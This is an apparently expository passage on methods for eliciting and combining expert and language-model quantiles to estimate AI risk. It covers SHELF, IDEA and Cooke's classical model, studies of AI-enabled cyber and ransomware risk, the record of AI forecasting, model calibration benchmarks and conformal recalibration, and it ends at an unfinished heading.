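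The experts first review a summary of the evidence, so that they don't rely only on the cases that come most easily to mind. Each then privately gives a plausible range and quartiles, tertiles or a roulette distribution. The facilitator displays the resulting curves, and the experts explain why they differ. Gosling (2018) describes the aim in *SHELF* as a consensus that the group reaches by sharing information.

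Experts may never fully agree, so the facilitator ends by asking the group what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion, as O'Hagan (2023) explains in *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*. An expert can accept that such an observer would give some weight to a colleague's view without adopting that view herself. The group answers using the probability method, judging how likely the quantity is to lie above or below chosen values. Switching from quantiles to probabilities makes it harder for experts to simply defend the numbers they gave earlier.

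The choice between the two procedures depends on which failure worries the developer more. In a SHELF workshop, a forceful expert can dominate the group, or the experts can settle on an overconfident view because they want to agree. The IDEA protocol limits these problems by keeping the final answers private, but the result is then calculated from those answers and may not match what anyone on the panel believes.

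### Experts on AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues ran their pilot as a two-hour online workshop using the IDEA protocol. They chose five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Those times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours for the chosen tasks. For each task, the experts estimated a criminal group's chance of successfully creating malware if that task were the hardest its language model could solve. The researchers told them that the chance without a language model was 25%. The experts had 7.5 minutes for a first answer, 5 for discussion and 2.5 for a final answer.

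The estimates rose to 30–35% for the models available at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Each expert gave a single probability for each task, so the answers show how much the experts disagreed but not how unsure each one was. Some experts felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty pushed them to raise their estimate each time.

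The researchers had split the panel into two groups, and on the fourth task, discussion brought the answers within each group closer together but moved the groups further apart. The members of one group first answered 40%, 55% and 60%, then 55%, 60% and 60%. In the other group, answers of 32% and 35% both became 33%. The gap between the two averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a capable model would help them a lot. The second thought that performance on neat puzzles is weak evidence of how well a model can do the messy work of real malware development. Five people are too few to tell how much of the movement came from good arguments and how much from group pressure. But a developer who had consulted only one of the groups would have greatly overestimated how much the experts agreed.

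For the larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts considered ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals steal and lock data and demand payment. The researchers broke this risk into factors such as the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per attack. They asked the experts about ten factors, each at five levels of AI capability. Each level corresponded to a task from Cybench or from BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities.

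That made 50 estimates per expert. For each estimate, the expert answered all four steps of the question and gave a written reason, so each expert supplied 200 numbers per round. The experts worked in their own time over weeks or months. Between the two rounds, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) led an online workshop on the main disagreements. To save effort, the researchers left out steps that attackers already completed at least 85% of the time without AI.

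The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1. They also checked whether experts gave wider intervals when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as someone who took the disagreement seriously might. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. A low correlation doesn't prove that an expert was overconfident, since the group may have been wrong. A few answers were odd. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the figure without AI, and another gave the same estimate for all five tasks.

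Giving experts a figure for the case without AI provides a useful reference point, but it can also anchor their estimates. Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would accept such figures uncritically. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities he was checking, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and one set of figures.

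Tying the questions to benchmark tasks lets researchers estimate the risk from a new model from its score, without reconvening the panel. This works only until models solve every task. After that, all stronger models get the same estimate.

The intervals also omit part of the tail. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues explain that the experts' limits reflect uncertainty about each factor's average value, not how much it varies from case to case. For example, an expert might be 90% confident that the average ransomware attack costs between \$100,000 and \$500,000, while knowing that a few attacks cost tens of millions. The researchers warn that their method probably underestimates total risk when the tail is heavy, and recommend modelling such risks separately. A developer who wants the 99th percentile of damage per attack has to ask the expert for it explicitly, then ask how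 unsure they are about that figure.

### A panel of 272 experts

The largest of these studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), fixed the values and asked for probabilities. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk from AI over the next five years, the experts spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than \$100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. The experts answered once assuming that organisations and governments would continue their existing practices, and again assuming that they would adopt pragmatic safeguards.

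Without new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive pressure to release unsafe systems. A probability of 21.5% means that the threshold for catastrophe is at roughly the 78th percentile of the panel's averaged distribution. With safeguards, five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 remained above 5%.

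The 95% confidence interval around the 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It shows how precisely the researchers measured the panel's average opinion, not whether that opinion is right. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

The thresholds make the figures hard to interpret. A loss of \$100 billion is far more likely than a million deaths, and Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so two experts who both answered 15% may have had very different disasters in mind. The paper describes the second-highest level as losses of up to \$10 billion, so a loss of \$50 billion appears to fit neither of the top two levels.

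The five levels may also have inflated the probabilities of the worst outcomes. When people divide probability among categories, they tend to spread it too evenly. O'Hagan found signs of this when he asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. They gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7% when it was one category, but a total of 10.4% when he split it in two. An expert who spread her probability evenly over five levels of harm would give catastrophe 20%, however likely it was. The panel did not simply spread its probability evenly, since that would give an average severity of 3 out of 5, and its average for dangerous capabilities was 3.49. But the bias could easily account for part of a 5% or 10% figure. Researchers could measure it by giving half of a future panel a scale that divides the milder levels more finely, then checking whether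 the probability of catastrophe falls.

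## Checking and combining expert quantiles

A panel's 95th percentiles are useful only if true values exceed them about 5% of the time. Researchers can check this by asking experts questions with known answers or by waiting for forecasts to resolve. Either way, most people's intervals turn out to be too narrow.

### How often intervals contain the truth

People's 90% intervals have typically contained the true value only 30% to 60% of the time in experiments with general-knowledge questions, such as the populations of cities. If the misses fall equally on both sides, the true value exceeds the stated 95th percentile in 20% to 35% of cases instead of 5%. People do no better with a less extreme range. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) reports that when Alpert and Raiffa asked in 1969 for ranges that should contain half of the true values,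 twice as many values fell outside as inside. Alpert and Raiffa warned that telling everyone to widen their ranges isn't enough, because the errors varied a lot between people and between questions.

The four-step question, in which people rate their confidence in their own limits, reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. In an experiment in *How To Survey Confidence*, 80% intervals obtained this way contained the truth 68.1% of the time. Regular feedback seems to help more. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* lists weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers as groups with little or no overconfidence. Someone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe doesn't get the kind of daily feedback that weather forecasters get.

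Professional experts also do badly on questions from their own fields. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 such questions in total, about 12 per study. For about three-quarters of the experts, a statistical test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that their quantiles were calibrated.

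That test doesn't measure coverage directly. An expert can fail it because her medians are consistently too high, even if her intervals contain every true value. She can also pass with intervals that are much too narrow. With ten questions, an expert whose 90% intervals miss four true values, two on each side, still passes if the other six split evenly around her medians.

### Cooke's classical model

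The 49 studies used the classical model, which the Dutch-based mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. It tests each expert and gives more weight to those who do well. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Add seed questions to the questions of interest. These come from the experts' field, and the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For every question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.
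2. Compute a calibration score. The three percentiles divide the scale into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If $p_i$ are these expected shares and $s_i$ are the actual shares over $N$ seed questions, the score is
$$C = \Pr\Bigl[\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_i s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\Bigr],$$
where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. This is roughly the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
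3. Compute an information score, which rewards narrow distributions. The analyst takes a range slightly wider than all the experts' answers and finds the share $r_i$ of it that each bin covers. The score is $\sum_i p_i\ln(p_i/r_i)$, averaged over the questions.
4. Multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight. An expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets a weight of zero. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.
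5. Choose the cut-off. The usual way is to try each possible one and keep the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.
6. For each question of interest, take the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. On one question, Expert A's percentile values are 10, 30 and 70, and Expert B's are 80, 90 and 110. The range runs from 0 to 120. The information scores for this question are 0.45 for A and 1.05 for B. For simplicity, suppose these scores are also the experts' averages over all ten questions.

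| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values below the 5th percentile | 0 | 2 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 5 | 3 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95th | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Product | 0.31 | 0.015 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 95% | 5% |

Expert B's intervals are half as wide, which raises the information score by a factor of 2.3, but B's calibration score is 49 times lower. With a cut-off of 0.05, B would get no weight. Calibration scores usually vary much more than information scores, so narrow intervals help an expert mainly against others who are about equally well calibrated.

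The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for questions that depend on one another.

### Performance weights on new questions

Early comparisons were biased towards the classical model. It outscored equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these comparisons used the model's own score and the same seed questions used to set the weights.

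Cooke and colleagues removed the second problem by using 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the panel, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights winning at least that many would be less than one in five million. On average, the performance-weighted panel's combined score was 1.63 times that of the equally weighted panel.

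The gain from performance weights came entirely from narrower distributions. The average calibration score was slightly worse with performance weights than with equal weights (0.43 against 0.54), though both are close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average. A developer who mainly worries that the true failure rate will exceed the stated 95th percentile therefore has less to gain from weighting than the combined score suggests.

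The weights also depend heavily on which seed questions the analyst uses. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, so there were 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received weight with at least one of these choices, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 across the choices. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence supports the method rather than any particular set of weights.

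Critics doubt that a small number of questions can identify the best experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, whereas an expert typically makes about ten.

Cooke and colleagues answer with a test of whether experts really differ. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who differ only by luck. If the real differences were also luck, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled panels' averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. They estimate that luck might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. The test compares performance only on seed questions, so it can't show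 that the best performers give better answers to the questions of interest.

Other ways of combining experts' answers may work better still. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) tested a Bayesian method, which treats the answers as evidence and combines them by the rules of probability. On most questions in Cooke's older collection of 45 studies, it had a better logarithmic score than the classical model, though its advantage was larger over equal weights or a single random expert.

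For point predictions, how the analyst combines the experts' answers matters more than how the analyst weights them. Cooke and colleagues compared errors on about 570 seed questions. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as averaging their whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median. Averaging the medians also gave errors 1.65 times as large as taking the median of a performance-weighted distribution. Switching from equal to performance weights therefore reduced errors by a factor of only 1.13 (1.65 divided by 1.46).

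### Averaging quantiles or averaging probabilities

An analyst can average the experts' quantiles by taking the mean of their 5th percentiles, the mean of their medians and the mean of their 95th percentiles. She can instead average their probabilities by taking the mean chance they give to each possible value. The classical model averages probabilities. Averaging quantiles is easier because the analyst doesn't have to fill in the parts of each distribution that the expert left unstated.

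The two methods can give very different estimates of the tail. Suppose one expert's median for a failure rate is $10^{-8}$ and another's is $10^{-4}$, and each expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude.

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | $10^{-8.8}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-7.2}$ |
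| Expert 2 | $10^{-4.8}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3.2}$ |
| Average of quantiles | $10^{-6.8}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5.2}$ |
| Average of probabilities | $10^{-8.6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-3.4}$ |

Averaging the two experts' 95th percentiles gives $(-7.18-3.18)/2 = -5.18$ on the logarithmic scale, or about one in 150,000. The analyst can instead average the experts' probabilities. Expert 1 gives almost no chance to rates near $10^{-4}$, so the combined chance of exceeding such a rate is half of Expert 2's. The combined 95th percentile is therefore Expert 2's 90th percentile, $-4+1.28\times0.5 = -3.36$, or about one in 2,300. This rate is 66 times as high as the one from averaging the percentiles.

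Averaging probabilities treats the experts' estimates as competing predictions, one of which may be right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends a similar approach when you have no idea which expert to trust. If one expert gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%.

Averaging quantiles on the logarithmic scale assumes that the experts err in opposite directions, so the truth lies between their estimates, and that each expert's stated uncertainty is about right. In this example, each expert gives the combined 90% interval a less than 1% chance of containing the true rate.

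The result of averaging quantiles also depends on the scale. If the analyst averages the two 95th percentiles as plain failure rates instead of logarithms, she gets one in 3,000, close to the result of averaging probabilities. Averaging probabilities gives the same answer on either scale.

Neither method explains why the experts disagree so much. Two independent estimates with these standard deviations would differ by four orders of magnitude only about once in 65 million cases. Either at least one expert must be overconfident or the experts have understood the question differently, and the facilitator should find out which before combining their estimates.

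The case for averaging quantiles is strongest when the experts are already well calibrated and differ only a little. Averaging probabilities then adds their disagreement to the uncertainty they have already stated, so the combined distribution can be too wide. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that the two averages have the same mean but that the average of quantiles always has the lower variance. Taylor and Meng describe the average of quantiles as potentially better calibrated.

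The average of experts' quantiles has often been overconfident. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, tested this average in 49 studies. A test at the 5% level would reject its calibration in 28 of them, and a test at the 0.1% level in 15. Calibrated forecasts would fail the first test in two or three studies and the second in almost none.

The choice of how to combine expert quantiles matters because experts on AI disagree substantially. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on LEAP, a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. It attributes about half of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Averaging quantiles would discard the half that comes from disagreement, making the combined standard deviation at least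 29% smaller.

Averaging probabilities is the safer default for a tail estimate, but the result depends heavily on who is on the panel. Suppose each of 20 experts holds one of the two views in the table. If nobody holds the pessimistic view, the combined 95th percentile is one in 15 million. With one pessimist it rises to about one in 670,000, and with two to one in 10,000. A developer should therefore publish the individual answers along with the combined figure.

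### The record of forecasts about AI

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, but an inaccurate median doesn't show that the forecaster's interval was too narrow. In late 2025, LEAP asked how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute gives no interval for this forecast, so the result may still have been within the range that many experts considered plausible. The score is also coarse, since it represents 5 problems out of 15.

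Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers more questions, again with medians only. It analyses a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Quantity | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
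| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$4.7 billion | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |

The forecasters did well on several benchmarks, partly because OpenAI's o3 model had raised some of the starting scores while some forecasters had yet to answer. They did worse on the consequences of progress. They underestimated revenue by almost half and gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. They also underestimated scores on Cybench, one of the benchmarks that Murray and colleagues used to question experts about cyberattacks.

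Forecasts that do come with intervals have a poor record. On the forecasting platform Hypermind, people predicted the best scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In the first year, both scores landed in the far upper tail of the combined forecast. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that a year later, MATH was within the predicted range but MMLU was again far outside it, so three of the four forecasts missed.

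The platform, Hypermind, may be partly at fault. One of the forecasters said in a comment on *AI forecasting one year in* that it limited how wide a distribution could be. The forecaster thought there was a 40% chance that with a wider distribution, their 90% interval would have included the first MMLU result, but was 90% sure that the MATH score would still have been above their 95th percentile.

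On Metaculus, another forecasting platform, intervals were too narrow in both directions. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 numerical questions about AI and found only two outcomes between the 25th and 75th percentiles, where calibrated forecasts would put about eight. If the questions were independent, calibrated forecasts would have a 0.2% chance of capturing two or fewer. Of the 14 misses, eight were towards faster or less safe progress than predicted and six towards slower or safer progress, so shifting every forecast in the same direction wouldn't have fixed them. Metaculus's yes-or-no forecasts about AI show no clear fault, but 64 questions are too few to settle whether they are calibrated, according to *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record*.

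The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected probabilities from 169 experts and superforecasters. The table, with figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the average probability that each group gave to what later happened.

| Outcome | Experts on the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
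| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these are the chances of progress at least that fast, only the superforecasters' 2.3% puts an outcome outside a central 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side. The outcomes surprised the subject experts but would still fall within their 90% intervals. Since all four outcomes reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, they are weaker evidence of calibration than four unrelated outcomes would be. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they don't underestimate progress in every technology.

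### Seed questions for events nobody has seen

A seed question needs a known answer, so it usually concerns something that has already happened or been measured. Colson and Cooke acknowledge in *Expert Elicitation* that people turn to experts precisely when there are no data to check them against. This problem is worse for rare failures, because an expert may judge ordinary quantities very well and still have no insight into events no one has experienced.

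The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved with their estimates of existential risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so picking the participants with the best short-term records would not have favoured either the optimists or the pessimists. This doesn't show that accurate forecasters are bad at judging extreme risks, since nobody knows the right answers.

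Seed questions also provide little evidence about how well experts predict extreme quantiles. The classical model uses them to check the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. With ten questions per panel, the true value exceeds a calibrated expert's 95th percentile only once every two panels on average. Even if one expert answered all 580 questions in Cooke's collection, fewer than one true value would be expected to exceed a calibrated 99.9th percentile. The classical model gives no probability to values outside its range, which by convention extends 10% beyond the most extreme answers. A 99.9th percentile calculated from such a panel therefore mostly reflects that convention.

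Developers can narrow the gap by choosing seed questions that require the same kind of extrapolation. For example, an analyst could show experts how a model answered 1,000 prompts and ask them to estimate the highest per-prompt risk among another 100,000 prompts, which researchers have already measured. Experts who repeatedly underestimate such figures should get less weight on questions about rare failures. This would test judgement about the tail directly, though only for failures common enough to measure.

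For a catastrophe without precedent, the analyst can sometimes break the risk into steps and find seed questions for the familiar ones, such as how often criminals attempt an attack or how quickly companies repair a known flaw. The experts' estimates for steps that have never happened remain unchecked. If most of their uncertainty is about those steps, high weights based on the familiar ones give little reason to trust the combined tail estimate.

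## Asking language models for quantiles

Experts answer too few questions for anyone to check their 99th percentiles. A language model can answer thousands, so researchers can measure its coverage far more precisely. They have found that models, like people, give intervals that are too narrow.

### Four ways to get a quantile

The simplest way to get quantiles from a language model is to ask in words, either for limits at a stated level of confidence or for a whole distribution. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) had models choose a type of distribution, such as a normal or log-normal, and give its parameters. Like an expert's answer, the resulting distribution expresses stated uncertainty about a fixed number.

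A developer can also ask a model for its single best guess many times and take the quantiles of the answers. The spread of these quantiles depends on the sampling temperature as well as on what the model has learned. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will look certain. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) describes how to tune the temperature until the intervals have the right coverage on past questions, but doesn't test this method because it takes so many samples.

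If the answer fits in one token, a single query can return the probabilities of the most likely answers. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to answer in powers of ten and read the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. They then collected powers of ten, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reached the confidence level they wanted. They couldn't do this with the other companies' models, whose interfaces return too few probabilities.

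The last way is to train a small predictor, called a probe, on the model's internal activations. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue and sampled 100 continuations of each. They used the pinball loss to train the probe to predict seven quantiles of those samples, from the 2.5th percentile to the 97.5th. The trained probe can estimate all seven from one pass through the model.

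| Method | Cost per question | Access needed | What the quantiles describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in words | One answer | Outputs | The uncertainty the model states |
| Repeated sampling | Dozens to thousands of answers | Outputs | How much the model's answers vary |
| Token probabilities | One short answer | Probabilities of likely tokens | How the model divides probability among answers |
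| Probe | One pass, after training on 100 samples per example | Internal activations | A prediction of how the model's answers would vary |

*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts several dozen related methods by the same practical limits of compute and model access.

The probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's own samples on artificial series, but this doesn't measure how often they contained the true next number. The probe was also less accurate on unfamiliar data. When Piskorz and colleagues trained it on artificial series and tested it on real ones, its 90% intervals contained only 67.7% of the samples.

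Predicting a model's own outputs could be useful in itself for estimating tail risk. A developer could try training a probe to predict the severity of a model's replies to a prompt, instead of the next number in a series. But 100 samples per prompt would rarely include a one-in-10,000 reply, so the probe would have few such replies to learn from.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

Epstein and colleagues built a benchmark called FermiEval from Science Olympiad puzzles that ask for a rough estimate, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model on 500 questions. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the listed answer only 65% of the time.

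Asking GPT-4o-mini for more confidence made almost no difference to its coverage, which was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. People in O'Hagan's taxi experiment likewise gave much the same answer for "95% confident" and "almost sure". A model that does this hasn't really supplied an extreme quantile, even if the developer labels its answer as one. The token probabilities gave better coverage, at 85%, 89% and 90% for the same three levels, but this was still well short of the target at the 99% level.

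FermiEval may exaggerate models' overconfidence, because at least one of its listed answers is wrong. It lists $10^{13}$ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, but dividing the state's area by a penny's area gives about $4 \times 10^{14}$. A model that gave a narrow interval around the correct figure would count as overconfident.

Newer models did even worse on a different kind of question. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1; Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5; Gemini 3 Pro and Flash; and two DeepSeek models. Depending on the model, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. The figure was 42.6% for Claude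 Opus 4.5 and only 9.5% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The wording of the questions may explain some of this. Hobor and colleagues asked for a "95% confidence interval" around a population percentage, which a model could interpret as the margin of error of a large survey. That margin would be tiny even if the model was very uncertain about the survey's result.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested forecasts instead. It used 1,000 numerical questions from news articles, with answers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, and only models whose training data ended earlier. In the main test, a model could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025 before giving a 90% interval. None of the eleven models reached 90% coverage. The table shows eight of them.

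| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

If the misses fell equally on both sides, outcomes exceeded Gemini's stated 95th percentiles about 10% of the time and DeepSeek's about 19%, instead of the expected 5%. Some questions were easier than real forecasts. One asked how many deaths in the Air India crash had been confirmed by October 2025, but the crash happened in June, so a search could have found the answer.

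Coverage was worst for large numbers. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers over 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko also tested three models at the 80%, 90% and 95% confidence levels. Unlike GPT-4o-mini, these models widened their intervals when asked for more confidence, but not by enough, so coverage fell further short of the target at higher levels. The shortfall would probably be larger still at 99.9%.

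Newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company, so models released since this test may do better. Coverage depends at least as much on the type of question as on how new the model is. Claude Opus 4.5's 90% intervals contained 65% to 73% of the outcomes on the news questions, while its 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the population statistics.

The two studies differ on whether more reasoning helps. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from raising the reasoning effort. On the news questions, high effort raised Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% and Sonnet 4.5's from 70% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. The models had background information to reason about in those tests, whereas a model that doesn't know a statistic may gain little by thinking longer.

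Renda and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4 and o4-mini, to estimate averages from real datasets, such as the average cholesterol of a particular group of patients. The models' estimates were about as accurate as estimates from five randomly chosen data points. Combining o4-mini's estimates with some data usually gave a better result than the data alone, so a developer who can take even a few measurements should use both.

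### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model answers as if it used only part of the distribution it has inferred for the answer. In their theory, each time someone asks, the model uses a randomly positioned slice containing a share $\beta$ of the probability, and gives the quantiles of that slice as though they were those of the whole distribution.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.65 and the developer asks for a 95th percentile. The slice could begin anywhere from the bottom of the distribution to its 35th percentile, so the answer could lie anywhere between the 62nd and 97th percentiles of the full distribution.

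If the full distribution is well calibrated, an interval meant to leave out a share $a$ of outcomes has coverage of $\beta(1-a)$. GPT-4o-mini's 64% coverage at the 99% level implies a $\beta$ of about 0.65. The theory then predicts coverage of 58% at the 90% level and 61% at the 95% level, close to the observed 63% and 59%. But a model that always gave an interval of the same width, whatever the requested level, would produce a similar pattern, so the fit is weak evidence for the theory.

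The theory also predicts that if a developer asks for the 95th percentile many times and takes the 95th percentile of the answers, the result will approach the 95th percentile of the full distribution, whatever the value of $\beta$. In the example, the answers are spread evenly between the 61.75th and 96.75th percentiles, and 95% of the way along that range is the 95th percentile. Epstein and colleagues prove this from their assumptions but report no experiment that tests it. Even if the method works, it recovers only what the model has inferred, which may be wrong.

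### Conformal recalibration

Conformal recalibration corrects a model's intervals without explaining why they are too narrow. It measures how far past answers fell outside the model's intervals and widens new intervals to match. For each of $n$ resolved questions with limits $L_i$ and $U_i$ and true answer $y_i$, compute

$$s_i = \max\{L_i-y_i,\; y_i-U_i\}.$$

The score is positive if the answer fell outside the interval and negative if it fell inside. To leave out a share $a$ of outcomes, sort the scores, find the one in position $k = \lceil(1-a)(n+1)\rceil$, and move both limits of every new interval outwards by that amount. (If the score is negative, the limits move inwards.)

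Suppose a model has given 90% intervals for 19 failure rates that the developer later measured. Twelve of the true rates fell inside their intervals, and the other seven missed by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.6 orders of magnitude. Here $k$ is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 1.0. If the model's next interval runs from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, the correction extends each end by one order of magnitude, so the new interval runs from one in a million to one in 1,000.

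This works because, if the new question is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the score has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no higher than the 18th smallest of the old scores. The guarantee holds however badly calibrated the model was to begin with.

Epstein and colleagues used 500 questions to set the correction and another 500 to test it. The corrected 99% intervals contained about 99% of the answers. The interval score, which penalises wide intervals and misses, fell by 54% for GPT-4o-mini and by an average of 59% across the three models.

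These intervals are valid but of little practical use. GPT-4o-mini's score was still 109 orders of magnitude after the correction. With 99% coverage, the score equals the average interval width plus twice the average distance by which missed values fall outside their intervals. If the intervals were 20 orders of magnitude wide, for example, the missed values would have to fall more than 40 orders of magnitude outside them on average. The method widens every interval by the same amount, which at 99% coverage depends on the few worst errors.

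Hobor and colleagues instead widened each interval in proportion to its original width, which brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. They describe the new intervals as 2 to 5 times wider, but under their formula each one reaches 2 to 5 original widths on each side of the best guess, which makes it 4 to 10 times as wide. Their recommended minimum of 15 resolved questions is also too low to guarantee 95% coverage, because with 15 questions the method can guarantee at most 15/16, or about 94%.

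To correct a quantile at level $p$, the developer needs at least $p/(1-p)$ resolved questions: 19 for the 95th percentile, 99 for the 99th and 999 for the 99.9th. These questions must also resemble the new one. No such set of questions exists for catastrophic AI failures, and a correction learned from news forecasts or common software faults may be far too small for them. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so a model could have 99% coverage overall and still miss on every question about rare failures, if these made up less than 1% of the total.

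### Panels of simulated experts

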